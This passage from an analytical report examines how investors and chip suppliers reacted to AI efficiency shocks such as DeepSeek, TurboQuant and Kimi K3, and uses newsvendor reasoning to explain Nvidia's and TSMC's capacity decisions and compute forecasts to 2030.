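|---|---|---|---|
| Taboga | Nvidia | Close on 24 January to close on 27 January | −17.0%, unadjusted |
| Taboga | SOX index of chip makers | Same | −9.1%, unadjusted |
| Taboga | Alphabet, Microsoft | Same | −4.2% and −2.1%, unadjusted |
| Taboga | Meta, Amazon | Same | +1.9% and +0.2%, unadjusted |
| Zhao | 217 AI providers and hardware makers | 21 to 28 January | −4.6%, abnormal |
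| Zhao | 733 firms that had discussed generative AI with investors | Same | +1.2% relative to firms that had not |
| Li | 38 Chinese computing suppliers | 20 January and the next ten trading days | +15.1%, abnormal |
| Li | 99 Chinese firms applying AI | Same | +4.9%, abnormal |

Zhao's average for suppliers is much smaller than Nvidia's loss partly because it weights every firm equally, including many hardware makers with little AI business. Suppliers that had discussed generative AI on earnings calls in the previous two years fell about three percentage points further than those that had not. The measured loss is probably also smaller because the window includes 21 January, when OpenAI and its partners announced the $500 billion Stargate data-centre project, and the partial recovery on 28 January. Another event study, *Silicon Disruption* (2025), also found a significant fall in American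 chip shares.

Firms that might use DeepSeek gained about $200 billion in total, a third of what Nvidia alone lost. The gains were larger at firms short of money and at firms with secrets to protect, which fits Zhao's explanation that a cheap model they could run on their own machines was worth more to them. The gains also continued over the following month. This suggests that investors did not simply panic about everything connected with AI, although some may have moved money from chip makers into other technology companies without any view on who would use DeepSeek, which would produce part of the same pattern.

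The Chinese results are harder to reconcile with a general fear that efficient models need fewer chips, because shares in Chinese computing suppliers rose the most. Investors may have expected a successful Chinese model to bring business to Chinese hardware, regardless of its effect on demand elsewhere. Li's tests appear to count each firm once for every day in the window, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The results also depend on which index represents the market. Over the ten trading days after the release, the 152 firms together gained 5.9% measured against the CSI 300 index of large companies but only 1.1% against the CSI 1000, which covers smaller ones. Over 20 days, they gained 3.6% against the CSI 300 but lost 4.2% against the CSI 1000.

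All these studies examine one event, so they can't establish how investors usually respond to new models. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) examines many model releases. It measures how closely each company's share price had moved with growth in AI use on OpenRouter. Around releases by the leading developers, the shares most closely tied to AI use beat the least closely tied by 1.7% over five days, or 0.9% after adjusting for other known influences on returns. Releases by other developers had less effect.

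Investors therefore seem to treat a better model as good news for companies that gain when AI use grows. That is not quite the same as good news for chip demand, since retailers had the highest exposure of any industry. The adjusted result is only weakly significant, and the whole sample, from January 2024 to April 2026, falls within a boom.

### Microsoft's leases

A month after the DeepSeek sell-off, investors saw what looked like direct evidence that demand was falling. Analysts at TD Cowen, an investment bank, wrote on 21 February 2025 that Microsoft had cancelled leases for "a couple of hundred megawatts" with at least two data-centre operators. Data Center Frontier's *Does It Matter If Microsoft Is Cancelling AI Data Center Leases?* adds that Microsoft had reportedly let more than a gigawatt of preliminary agreements expire. *Microsoft cancels leases for AI data centers, analyst says*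 (Vlastelica and Purnell, 2025) reports that Microsoft was also moving some planned international spending to the United States.

Microsoft's shares fell only slightly on the next trading day, according to Quartz's *Microsoft is canceling data center leases, analysts say*. They fell a little over 1% on 26 March, when TD Cowen reported further withdrawals in the United States and Europe. These small falls are hard to interpret, because a company that spends less on data centres also has more cash for its shareholders. Its suppliers' shares would be a better test of whether investors expected demand for AI computing to fall.

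Microsoft attributed some of the cancellations to delays in buildings and power, a reason unrelated to demand. It also said that its plan to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that fiscal year was on track. Fidelity's *Microsoft pulls back from more data center leases in US and Europe* reports TD Cowen's finding that Google was taking over the abandoned capacity abroad, and Meta in the United States. Microsoft's guidance weakened for a time before reversing course. The cancellations were therefore an accurate sign of Microsoft's own plans for about a quarter, but would have misled investors about the industry's plans from the start.

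### Two shocks in 2026

The closest parallel to DeepSeek came in March 2026, when Google publicised TurboQuant, an algorithm that reduces the memory an AI model needs for intermediate results by up to a factor of six. It does not shrink the model's parameters, so total memory use falls by less. On 26 March the main index of American chip shares fell 4.79%, with losses across the memory makers, according to The Financial News' *Will TurboQuant Burst the Semiconductor Bubble?* (2026).

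Less than a week later, shares in Micron, one of the largest memory makers, were up almost 12% at one point in the day. The Financial News' *Memory stocks such as Micron surge* (2026) attributes the rise to analysts who had begun to argue that the fears were overstated, and to investors' hopes that the war involving Iran was about to end. Memory stayed scarce, and its price kept rising steeply. Prices might have risen even further without TurboQuant, since a shortage this severe would make even a considerable saving in memory hard to see in prices.

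Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released on 16 July 2026, reminded many investors of DeepSeek. The S&P 500 fell 1.5%, the same as in January 2025, but the losses hit different companies. Nvidia lost 4.6%, while two rival Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, lost 35% and 17%. Taboga attributes the difference to price. Running a standard set of tests cost 29% less on K3 than on GPT-5.6 Sol, a far smaller saving than DeepSeek had offered, so K3's release mainly showed that Zhipu and MiniMax had a strong new competitor.

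InternetUA's *Китайська модель Kimi K3 від Moonshot AI обвалила акції чипмейкерів США* (2026), summarising a Wall Street Journal article, attributes a weekly loss of about 10% in the chip index to fears that cheap Chinese models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 would reduce demand for computing. Yet shares in Chinese chip makers rose. According to *Moonshot is creating new winners and losers in the AI trade* (2026), investors in China expected more competition between developers to increase spending on infrastructure. Within days, Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers because it lacked the computing to serve them.

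Chip shares were also falling for other reasons that month. *Memory, Data Storage Stocks Slide in Tech Selloff* (Seal) reports that Micron's shares fell about 5% in premarket trading after its competitor Samsung reported a 19-fold rise in profit. No new algorithm or cheap model was involved. A 5% fall on the day of efficiency news is therefore not much evidence that the news caused it.

### Mistake or repriced risk?

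Many people in the industry thought the DeepSeek sell-off was a mistake. In a post that Monday, reproduced in Crossing Wall Street's *CWS Market Review* (2025), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, invoked the Jevons paradox and predicted that use would soar as AI became more efficient. *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout* (Kahn, 2025) also argued that the danger to Nvidia might be smaller than investors assumed. Later events seem to support these views. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in early 2025 to $82 billion a year later, which Taboga describes as the Jevons paradox in practice.

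Nvidia's growth shows that DeepSeek did not cause a slump, but not that cheaper models raised demand. Nvidia's revenue would also have risen if efficiency had reduced demand, as long as better models and wider adoption more than made up for it. Estimates of how strongly customers respond to lower prices leave that possibility open.

Investors can also be right to sell even if good news follows. A share price reflects an average over possible futures, so Nvidia's 17% fall may mean only that a bad one had become more likely. If a slump in AI spending would halve Nvidia's value, and investors had previously given a slump no chance, the fall implies that they raised that chance to 34%, since 0.34 × 50% = 17%. If a slump would remove 70% of Nvidia's value, the implied chance is 24%. Those are large revisions in response to one model, but not absurd for a company whose sales depended on a few customers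 continuing to spend at record rates.

The repeated recoveries are only weak evidence against this. AI shares fell noticeably in four of the seven episodes: mid-2024, DeepSeek, TurboQuant and Kimi K3. If each had carried a one-in-four risk of a slump, the industry would still have had about a 32% chance (0.75⁴) of avoiding one all four times. The four episodes were also not independent tests, because the same boom in spending followed all of them.

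The timing of the price falls is better evidence that investors made a mistake. DeepSeek published its $5.6 million figure on 27 December 2024, a month before the crash. Google's researchers first published TurboQuant in April 2025, almost a year before shares in memory-chip makers fell. Investors who were carefully estimating chip demand should have reacted sooner. They did learn in January that DeepSeek's cheap base model could become a reasoning model close to OpenAI's best, and that people wanted to use it. DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's American download chart the day before the crash. Even so, the delays suggest that publicity, as well as new information, affected prices.

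Nvidia's rebound of more than 8% on the Tuesday, also covered in Morningstar's *DeepSeek revelation hits US chip stocks, ASX data centres and uranium*, is consistent with an overreaction. The size of the overreaction depends on what the shares were worth beforehand. Morningstar's *AI stock rout* reports that the firm kept its estimate of Nvidia's fair value at $130 a share because it believed that demand for AI chips still exceeded supply. The price had fallen from about $143 to $118. By that estimate, Nvidia went from 10% too expensive to 9% too cheap in a day, so about half of the fall was a correction and the rest was an overreaction. The shares did not regain their earlier price until June, but new tariffs and export controls had come in the meantime.

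Option prices could provide better evidence because they show how widely investors' expectations are spread. If investors had become more worried about a slump, protection against a very large fall in Nvidia's shares should have become more expensive relative to protection against a small one. If they had instead mistakenly concluded that chip sales would be lower, their sales forecasts should have fallen soon after the news and recovered as orders came in. Bernstein's calculation points to lower expected growth over many years, which could result from either belief.

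A longer record of rebounds would also help show whether investors overreact to efficiency scares. If chip shares regularly beat equally risky shares in the months after a scare, investors are repeatedly overreacting. The three scares between January 2025 and July 2026 are too few to tell, and buyers of AI shares did well in most months of that period anyway. The most informative case would be a large efficiency gain when chips were plentiful. Hyperscalers could then reduce their orders without losing capacity to a competitor, and their guidance over the next two quarters would show whether they wanted to.

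## How do suppliers decide how much to build?

Suppliers weigh the profit they would miss by building too little against the money they would lose on unused capacity. The balance differs by type of company, so a chip designer and a factory owner can accept the same forecast and still plan for very different amounts. Suppliers also have to decide early, whereas investors can sell their shares the day they lose faith in AI. For example, a factory that TSMC announced in October 2026 will not produce chips until 2028.

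### From an AI developer to a power plant

An AI developer that expects more customers asks a cloud company for more computing. The cloud company orders chips from a designer such as Nvidia and finds a building for them. The designer orders wafers from a foundry, usually TSMC, and memory from one of the few firms that make it. Packaging companies mount the processor and memory on a substrate, the small board that connects them to the rest of the server. The foundry and the memory makers need machines from equipment makers, and the finished data centre needs electricity.

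Large orders take years to deliver. In August 2026 Nvidia announced that Amazon would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs by mid-2028, according to StatementDog's *輝達 (NVDA) 2027 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. Starting up the hardware is quicker. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers put Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation took.

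Factories and buildings take longer to add. TSMC expects its latest addition, a factory in Tainan for 3-nanometre chips, to start production in the first half of 2028 (张, *台积电法说会*). The packaging firm SPIL will finish expanding its capacity for Nvidia by mid-2029, and the substrate maker Kinsus aims to complete its own expansion in the third quarter of 2028 (Supply Chain Market, *NVIDIA Expands Commitments With Supply Chain Partners To Support AI Infrastructure Buildout*, 2026). In early 2026, the technology blogger Alderson expected new memory factories to bring relief in 2028. Nvidia has also signed data-centre leases that should begin between early 2027 and early 2029 (Constellation Research, *Nvidia projects $432 billion annual revenue run rate on Q2 surge*).

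The lead times in the table come from these and similar cases. They are examples, and other projects may take more or less time.

| Step | Recent lead time | Who loses if demand fails |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Years for new capacity, much less for chips already running | Its investors, then the cloud company it stops paying |
| Cloud company | Two years of deliveries for Amazon's order | Its shareholders and lenders, who have paid for the chips |
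| Chip designer | Nvidia's supply agreements run to the end of the decade | The designer, on unsold chips and on parts it has promised to buy |
| Foundry | 15 to 20 months for TSMC's new Tainan factory | The foundry, which owns the factory |
| Packaging and substrates | About 31 months for SPIL, 20 to 22 for Kinsus | The packaging firm, minus anything its customer has paid in advance |
| Memory | About two years | The memory maker, and buyers with fixed-price contracts |
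| Equipment | 9 to 11 months from installing machines to production at TSMC's second Arizona factory, plus the wait for delivery | The equipment maker, if customers cancel |
| Buildings and power | Six months to two and a half years for Nvidia's leases; cloud companies told TSMC they had worked on their power supply for five or six years | Whoever signed the lease or power contract |

A supplier that approves a factory now is relying on a forecast of demand two years ahead, and small errors in the growth rate compound. If it plans for growth of 50% a year and demand grows 70% a year, its factory will be 22% too small after two years.

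Equipment makers' sales swing the most, because chip companies buy new machines mainly when they expand. Suppose the world's factories can make 100 chips a year, then 150, then 200, and then demand levels off. Equipment makers sell enough machines to make 50 more chips a year in each of the two expansions and almost none afterward, though demand for chips hasn't fallen. They therefore have good reason to add capacity slowly, even in a boom.

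### The newsvendor model

Operations researchers describe decisions like these with the newsvendor model. A newspaper seller has to choose in the morning how many papers to buy. Leftover papers are worthless in the evening, and each customer who finds none left is a lost sale. The seller should keep adding papers until

chance that demand is covered = lost profit / (lost profit + loss on unsold capacity)

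Both amounts on the right are per unit. Suppose a chip sells for 100 and costs 25 to make. One more chip earns 75 if it sells and loses 25 if it doesn't. If the existing chips have a 60% chance of covering demand, the additional chip earns 0.4 × 75 − 0.6 × 25 = 15 on average, so it is worth making. Once the chance reaches 75%, the average gain is zero and the designer should stop. The formula gives the same answer, 75 / (75 + 25) = 0.75.

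Now suppose that a unit of factory capacity earns 40 if customers use it and loses 60 if it stands idle. The formula gives 40 / (40 + 60) = 0.40, so the owner should build until there is a 40% chance that capacity covers demand.

If both firms expect demand between 50 and 150 million chips, with every amount equally likely, their median forecast is 100 million. The designer wants 125 million chips, and the factory owner builds enough capacity for 90 million. Customers can't buy more than the factory makes, so there is a 60% chance of a shortage even though neither firm has misjudged demand. A shortage is therefore poor evidence that suppliers' forecasts were too low.

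More uncertainty widens the gap between the two plans. If demand could be anything from zero to 200 million chips, the median is still 100 million, but the designer now wants 150 million and the factory owner builds enough for only 80 million.

The designer can close the gap by taking on some of the factory's risk. Suppose that, in the same units as the designer's profit, the factory earns 4 on each unit of capacity it uses and loses 6 on each it leaves idle, which keeps its ratio at 0.40. With demand between 50 million and 150 million, it builds enough for 90 million chips and sells 82 million on average. If the designer promises to pay 5 for each idle unit, the factory's loss falls to 1 and its ratio rises to 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.80. It then builds enough for 130 million chips and sells 98 million on average. The designer earns 75 on each of the 16 million additional chips, or 1.2 billion, and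 pays an average of 160 million for idle capacity, so a designer with margins this high should be willing to guarantee a lot of other companies' capacity.

### What Nvidia has promised to buy

Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, was 75% in the quarter ending in July 2026, the same as in the invented example. When unsold chips are worthless, the newsvendor ratio equals the gross margin. Morningstar reports that Nvidia expects its margin to be about 72.5% in fiscal 2028 because of memory prices. That would lower the ratio only slightly.

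The real ratio could be higher or lower. If Nvidia could sell leftover chips for 15 each, it would lose 10 on each and the ratio would rise to 0.88. If half of the customers it turned away waited for the next delivery, it would lose half the profit and the ratio would fall to 0.60. Nvidia should build above the median in all of these cases.

Nvidia's purchases fit that result. Its commitments to buy supplies and reserve capacity rose from $119 billion to $279 billion in one quarter, and then to $390 billion by late October 2026. Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026) attributes the latest increase mainly to long-term memory contracts. Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, gave the same reason for the earlier increase and, Gerut reports, linked it to the higher memory prices Nvidia expected in 2027. Because higher prices raise the cost of buying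 the same amount of memory, the commitments grew much faster than the number of chips Nvidia plans to make.

Even so, $390 billion equals almost two years of Nvidia's expected production costs. Its forecast implies revenue of about $730 billion in fiscal 2028, and at a gross margin of 72.5%, its products would cost about $200 billion to make that year. If Nvidia needed only half of what it had ordered, and suppliers held it to the contracts, it would have to pay about $195 billion for things it could not use. That is a little over a third of the gross profit it expects in fiscal 2028, so the commitments make sense if Nvidia thinks a slump that deep is fairly unlikely.

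Some of the money goes directly into suppliers' factories. Nvidia's agreements with the packaging company Amkor total nearly $3 billion and include advance payments, and it is providing several billion dollars for SPIL's expansion. In October 2026 it announced deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, testing and optical parts. *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity* (Uko, 2026) describes these deals as reserving capacity at nearly every stage of production. The October plans included multiplying substrate capacity by 2.5 over three years and doubling testing capacity from 2026 to 2027.

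These deals also keep capacity away from competitors. Kinsus, for example, will more than triple the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia. A company might reserve more than it expects to need if doing so also stops a rival from expanding, so the commitments overstate Nvidia's confidence in demand by an unknown amount.

A buyer can lose money on a long contract even if demand does not fall. A buyer that fixes a memory price during a shortage gains if the market price keeps rising. But if new factories open in 2028 and the market price falls to half the contract price, that buyer pays twice as much as a competitor who waited.

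### Taking on the customers' risk too

Nvidia has also taken on risks from its customers. Its guarantees total $118 billion, according to 东方财富网's *英伟达财报电话会* (2026), of which up to $105 billion is credit support for a campus in Ohio that will house computing for OpenAI. For some smaller cloud companies, Nvidia reassures banks by promising to pay for a minimum amount of a data centre's capacity, and in return it takes a share of rental revenue above that minimum. It has also given reliable customers longer to pay, and they owed it $81 billion in late October. Nvidia's commitments to suppliers and customers together reached $540 billion, according to Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

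Kress has defended these arrangements by pointing out that if one customer changes its plans, another can use the same hardware. That is true when a single developer fails during a shortage. In an industry-wide slump there would be no other customer, and Nvidia would have unsold chips and supplies it didn't need just as it had to pay out on its guarantees. Kress also expects AI developers to provide about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, so more of its sales will depend on the companies it is supporting financially. Peddie, in *Nvidia financial results for Q2’26–FY’27*, thinks Nvidia is turning from a technology company into a finance company.

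Lenders noticed the change in July 2026, when reports circulated that Nvidia might guarantee as much as $250 billion for the Ohio project. According to an investor whom Gerut quotes, the yearly cost of insuring Nvidia's debt for five years rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured, which is about double but still low.

The leases add a different risk because they run for about fifteen years, while an AI chip probably stays useful for three to seven. Nvidia is therefore betting that each site will attract tenants for at least two generations of hardware, which requires demand to last much longer than the period covered by any published forecast of chip sales.

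### Packaging and memory

The part or production step in shortest supply limits how many AI chips can be made. If TSMC makes enough processors for 10 million chips, memory makers supply enough for 8 million and packaging firms can assemble 7 million, only 7 million chips can be finished. Building another processor factory would not add any chips until packaging and memory capacity caught up.

Epoch AI concluded in March 2026 that this had happened in 2025, when advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, limited production. Yet the cloud companies had told Wei, TSMC's chief executive, that TSMC's silicon was the bottleneck. Both accounts could be true, because TSMC also does much of the advanced packaging, and a cloud company waiting for chips has little reason to distinguish a packaging shortage from a silicon shortage.

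Each supplier also has to guess how much the others will build. A packaging firm can forecast AI demand correctly and still have idle machines because memory ran short. The risk of shortages elsewhere in the chain is a reason to build less, because it makes each additional unit less likely to sell.

By 2026 the worst known shortage was in memory. High-bandwidth memory and ordinary computer memory are made from the same kind of wafers, so making more high-bandwidth memory leaves less capacity for the ordinary kind. Alderson reports that the price of one common type of computer memory rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025. He estimated that memory supply would limit AI data centres to about 15 gigawatts until 2027. That looks too low compared with Lee and Greenbaum's model, in which the chips sold in 2026 alone draw about 18 gigawatts. But their model is based on expected sales,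 so it isn't proof that suppliers found the memory.

Memory supply responds slowly to higher prices because factories take years to build. If a manufacturer builds for today's prices and its competitors do the same, their new factories could all open in 2028 and create a glut. Long contracts with Nvidia protect the manufacturer against that risk, which helps explain why memory makes up so much of Nvidia's commitments.

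Suppliers can still get some additional output from existing factories. In November, Nvidia raised its fiscal 2028 forecast, three months after first publishing it, and cited increased supply as one reason.

### Does TSMC build too little?

*TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (Focus Taiwan, 2026) reports that in October 2026 TSMC raised its forecast of 2026 sales growth from a little over 40% to about 44% but kept its capex budget for the year at $60 billion to $64 billion. That looks far too cautious to a company waiting for chips. The Chinese business outlet Yicai reports that TSMC's C.C. Wei said the gap between supply and demand was still large. Customers were raising their requests while TSMC expanded, and he could not tell whether the gap would grow or shrink.

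TSMC could afford to spend more. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities, and its third-quarter capex of $13.8 billion was 30% of its revenue. The hyperscalers that buy its customers' chips are also increasing their spending faster than TSMC is. Nvidia expects the five largest to raise capex from almost $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of more than 60%. Analysts on average expect TSMC to spend $75 billion in 2027, 21% more than the midpoint of its 2026 range, and even the $90 billion that UBS forecasts would be an increase of only 45%. However, part of the hyperscalers' increase covers higher memory prices, which don't create demand for more TSMC wafers.

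The unchanged budget is weak evidence that TSMC is holding back. Sales in 2026 come from factories it built earlier, and most of what it spends now will affect output in 2028 or later. It had already raised the 2026 budget from its January range of $52–56 billion. Chipmaking machines are also scarce, so a bigger budget might only have meant a longer wait for delivery. TSMC has 20 to 25 projects under way (accounts of Wei's remarks differ), and plans 13 factories in Taiwan and another five or six abroad over the next few years. It expects to spend much more from 2026 to 2028 than it did from 2023 to 2025.

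In the past, TSMC rarely added capacity for a generation of chips once that generation had reached its planned size. It is now building three more factories for 3-nanometre chips, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, plus the additional one in Tainan, and is converting older production lines to make these chips. Wei told analysts that TSMC did not intend to leave business for others.

The newsvendor model helps explain why both sides can look at the same figures and disagree. TSMC's gross margin was 66% in the third quarter, so a wafer that sells for 100 costs 34 to make and earns 66. If idle capacity cost the full 34, the ratio would be 66 / (66 + 34) = 0.66, and TSMC should build well above the median forecast. But a shortage might cost TSMC only one year of profit before its next factory opens, while a slump could leave a factory empty for three years. Three idle years would cost 102, so the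 ratio would fall to 66 / (66 + 102) = 0.39, and TSMC should build well below the median. TSMC would use less material and energy in an idle factory, which would raise the ratio.

Building slowly is also less risky for TSMC than for most companies. Nearly every AI chip designer depends on it, so many of the customers it can't serve will wait, and it will earn the profit later. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that people in the supply chain saw the October call as an increasingly open show of its bargaining power. Waiting customers could still find another manufacturer or build their own factories. Tesla and SpaceX have started a chip factory project called Terafab, and TSMC is discussing whether it could use some of the capacity, on condition that TSMC runs any plant involved. If the project's backers paid for the buildings, TSMC could add output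 without bearing the whole cost if a factory sat empty.

TSMC also has reason to be cautious about demand outside AI. Wei said that rising component prices were hurting sales of consumer products, so TSMC was planning prudently for 2027. The AI boom has made memory expensive, which has reduced some of the demand for TSMC's other chips. Smartphones still provided 21% of its revenue in the third quarter.

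The evidence is consistent with TSMC building less than the AI industry wants because TSMC would own the empty factories if the industry were wrong about demand. It doesn't show that TSMC is building too little to serve its own shareholders. That depends mostly on how long a slump would last, which neither TSMC nor its customers can know in advance.

### Double ordering

Customers who expect a shortage have a reason to order more than they need. Suppose customers need 100 chips in total, the supplier has 70, and it fills the same percentage of every order. A customer that inflates its order gets a larger share, so the others inflate theirs too. If they all raise their orders by 43%, the supplier receives orders for 143 chips, and each customer gets the same number of chips as before. The shortage appears to be 73 chips, although it is really 30.

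An AI developer can cause the same problem by asking two cloud companies for the same capacity while it decides between them. If both companies order the chips, chip suppliers receive orders for twice as many as the developer needs. The excess can grow along the supply chain. If a cloud company, a chip designer, a packaging firm and a substrate maker each add 20% to be safe, the last order is about twice the original need (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.1).

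The false part of demand disappears when supply catches up. In the example, a supplier that expanded to 143 chips would see orders drop to 100 as soon as customers trusted it to deliver. It would then have idle capacity for 43 chips, although its customers' real needs had never fallen. Orders might drop further for a while if customers had built up stocks.

A small amount of double ordering could account for the additional shortage implied by Nvidia's August forecast for fiscal 2028. If 15% of the purchases customers planned for that year were duplicates or padding, real demand would grow by 70% instead of doubling (2 × 0.85 = 1.7). Nvidia's suppliers could support 70% growth, so there would be no additional shortage. Nobody has published a count of duplicate orders, so outsiders cannot tell whether the actual share is close to 15%.

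Nvidia makes inflated orders less rewarding by charging customers the same prices and giving priority to those with buildings and funding ready. A customer with room for 100 chips therefore gains little by asking for 143. TSMC sends its own teams to check the construction and power supply of American data centres. Both checks can catch orders for chips that the customer has no building to house. They are less useful when a cloud company has built a data centre for a tenant who later goes elsewhere.

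Advance payments discourage double ordering because few companies will pay twice for something they need once. But they can also lead suppliers to build too much. If Nvidia overestimates what its customers need and pays a supplier to expand, the supplier builds the excess capacity and Nvidia bears much of the loss.

### Rents and rationing

Chip rents are better evidence of a shortage than orders, since a company that rents a chip has to pay for it. Nvidia reported in November 2026 that customers were renewing multi-year contracts for its older Hopper chips at up to twice the original price. The rent for its newer B300 had risen more than 60% since launch. Nvidia also told investors that every cloud company it served was using all of its computing capacity.

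Rents for old chips would normally fall, because newer chips do the same work more cheaply. Rising rents therefore suggest that many customers can't get the newer ones. But these are Nvidia's own figures, and "up to twice" describes only the largest increases, so the average rise was smaller. Part of the rise may also come from memory prices. When they make new servers more expensive, owners of old ones can charge more even if demand hasn't changed.

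Nvidia said token prices had fallen by almost 60% since May, and it believes the lower prices increased use and so pushed up chip rents. A company that rents chips and sells tokens can afford higher rents and lower token prices only if each chip produces many more tokens than before or the company accepts a lower profit. If efficiency stops improving, some of these companies will no longer be able to afford the higher rents.

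Higher rents also increase the number of chips cloud companies should buy. If chips can still earn money after several years, a company that buys too many loses less on each extra one, so its newsvendor ratio rises. This reasoning is safe only while the shortage lasts, because a company that uses today's rents to value its chips in 2030 assumes that new factories won't have caught up with demand by then.

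AI developers have also rationed what they sell. Alderson reports that around March 2026, Anthropic reduced how much its Opus 4.6 model reasoned by default, temporarily removed some older models from its coding product Claude Code and turned off suggested prompts. Some Anthropic staff attributed service failures at the time to growth that was hard to forecast. Alderson acknowledges that customers suddenly switching from ChatGPT to Claude could have caused a temporary problem. But Alibaba Cloud also had trouble meeting demand. Its chief executive had complained in November 2025 that it could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers, and four months later one of its large models was producing only about six tokens a second on OpenRouter.

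Rationing makes demand harder to measure. If a developer answers the same number of requests with less reasoning, its records show fewer tokens than customers would have used. If it turns new customers away, as Moonshot did after releasing Kimi K3, their requests do not appear in its records. A forecaster who extrapolates from past use will then project the growth of supply and may mistake it for the growth of demand. Chip orders can overstate demand during the same shortage, since customers may order more chips than they need.

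## Do the forecasts to 2030 leave room for scaling to continue?

The forecasts leave room for the world's AI computing capacity to keep growing, but much more slowly than leading training runs have grown since 2020. If hyperscalers' capital spending follows the analysts' consensus, the installed stock of AI chips will be growing only about 1.5-fold a year by 2029. The leading developers' computing capacity could grow faster than the stock for a few years if they took a larger share of it, but at their recent pace they would be using every available chip by around 2028.

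### What flat spending would buy

In the consensus figures that Vanguard charts, the five hyperscalers' capex rises from $777 billion in 2026 to about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. Other estimates are similar. S&P Global's *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimates that the same companies will spend a further $5.3 trillion by 2030, close to the $5.4 trillion total of Vanguard's figures for 2026 to 2030. American Century's *From the Cloud to Chips* (2026), which includes two smaller cloud companies, shows capex growth peaking at 78% in 2026 and then dropping sharply.

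If spending stays flat, companies still add chips every year, and the chips keep improving. Suppose the stock of computing power has just tripled in a year, from 1 unit to 3, so companies added 2. If they keep spending the same amount and price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, they add 2.6 units the next year, then 3.4, then 4.4. Ignoring retirements, the stock rises to 5.6, 9.0 and 13.4 units, growing about 1.9-fold, 1.6-fold and 1.5-fold. If spending stayed flat for much longer, annual growth would approach 1.3-fold, matching the improvement in price-performance.

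For the stock to grow fourfold instead, companies would have to add 9 in the first year, 4.5 times as much as the year before. Because a dollar buys 1.3 times as much as it did a year earlier, spending would have to rise about 3.5-fold that year and about 3.1-fold (4 / 1.3) in each later year. Even if price-performance improved 1.49-fold a year, the faster of Epoch AI's two rates, spending would have to rise 2.7-fold every year.

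The table applies the same method to the consensus. It starts from Epoch AI's sales records for 2025 and assumes that worldwide spending on AI chips rises in line with the five companies' capex, that price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year, and that nobody retires chips.

| Year | Consensus capex | Change in capex | Chips added (million H100-equivalents) | Stock at year-end (million) | Growth of the stock |
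|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 (actual) | $416 billion | +73% | 14 | 21 | 3 times |
| 2026 | $777 billion | +87% | 34 | 55 | 2.6 times |
| 2027 | $1.1 trillion | +42% | 63 | 118 | 2.1 times |
| 2028 | $1.2 trillion | +9% | 89 | 206 | 1.8 times |
| 2029 | $1.1 trillion | −8% | 106 | 312 | 1.5 times |
| 2030 | $1.2 trillion | +9% | 150 | 462 | 1.5 times |

For 2026 this gives 34 million new H100-equivalents, close to the 35 million that the recent trend in chip sales implies. With the faster improvement in price-performance, the stock would reach about 755 million in 2030 but would still be growing only 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year by then. Retiring old chips would make little difference, because all the chips sold up to the end of 2025 would make up less than 5% of the stock in 2030. Rising memory prices are a bigger problem, because if they cancelled the whole improvement in price-performance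 in 2027, companies would add 48 million H100-equivalents that year instead of 63 million.

### Could training runs stay on trend?

In the table, the stock grows 22-fold from the end of 2025 to the end of 2030. Training compute would grow about 3,100-fold over the same period if it grew fivefold a year.

Training runs can grow faster than the stock of AI chips for years because they use so little of it. In mid-2030, all the chips in the consensus forecast, running at a third of their peak speed, would take about 70 days to complete a run 3,100 times as large as the one for Grok 4 in mid-2025. Spread over nine months, the run would occupy about a quarter of the world's AI computing. If training compute grew only fourfold a year, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, a mid-2030 run would need about 8% over the same period.

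A single run on that scale is physically conceivable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) take roughly this view in the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the evidence written with advisers from more than 30 countries. They consider exponential growth in compute "technically feasible" until around 2030, without fundamental bottlenecks in chip manufacturing or energy production. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* estimated that chip makers could supply enough chips for a run of 9 × 10²⁹ operations, about 1,800 times as many as Grok 4's training used. Its range for the chips available was 20 million to 400 million H100-equivalents, or from less than 5% of the 2030 stock in the table to most of it.

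Bengio and colleagues are much less sure that anyone would pay for such a run. They estimate that the computing for current leading runs costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to cost $1 billion to $10 billion. If costs kept growing at their past rate of 3.5 times a year, $500 million would become about $260 billion after five years, more than a fifth of the consensus capex for 2030. Bengio and colleagues warn that companies may sharply reduce their investment if it fails to bring in revenue. They also present four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, developed with the OECD, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They consider all four plausible, so their view that scaling is feasible does not rule out a large slowdown.

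Longer training runs, one source of past growth, may stop contributing even sooner. Epoch AI found that the time leading language models spend in training has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. It also argues that runs of more than about nine months don't make economic sense. On the recent trend, developers would reach that length around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If training compute grows fivefold a year and longer runs account for a factor of 1.4, growth without them is about 3.6-fold a year. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips at once. They may also reach the limit later than the trend implies, since outside estimates put the largest recent runs at only three to four months.

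A scaling law would still hold if compute grew more slowly, but each improvement would take longer to reach. Under the 2022 formula, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss. A developer whose compute grows fivefold a year gets ten times as much in 17 months, but at 1.5-fold growth a year it takes almost six years.

### When the leading developers run out of chips to take

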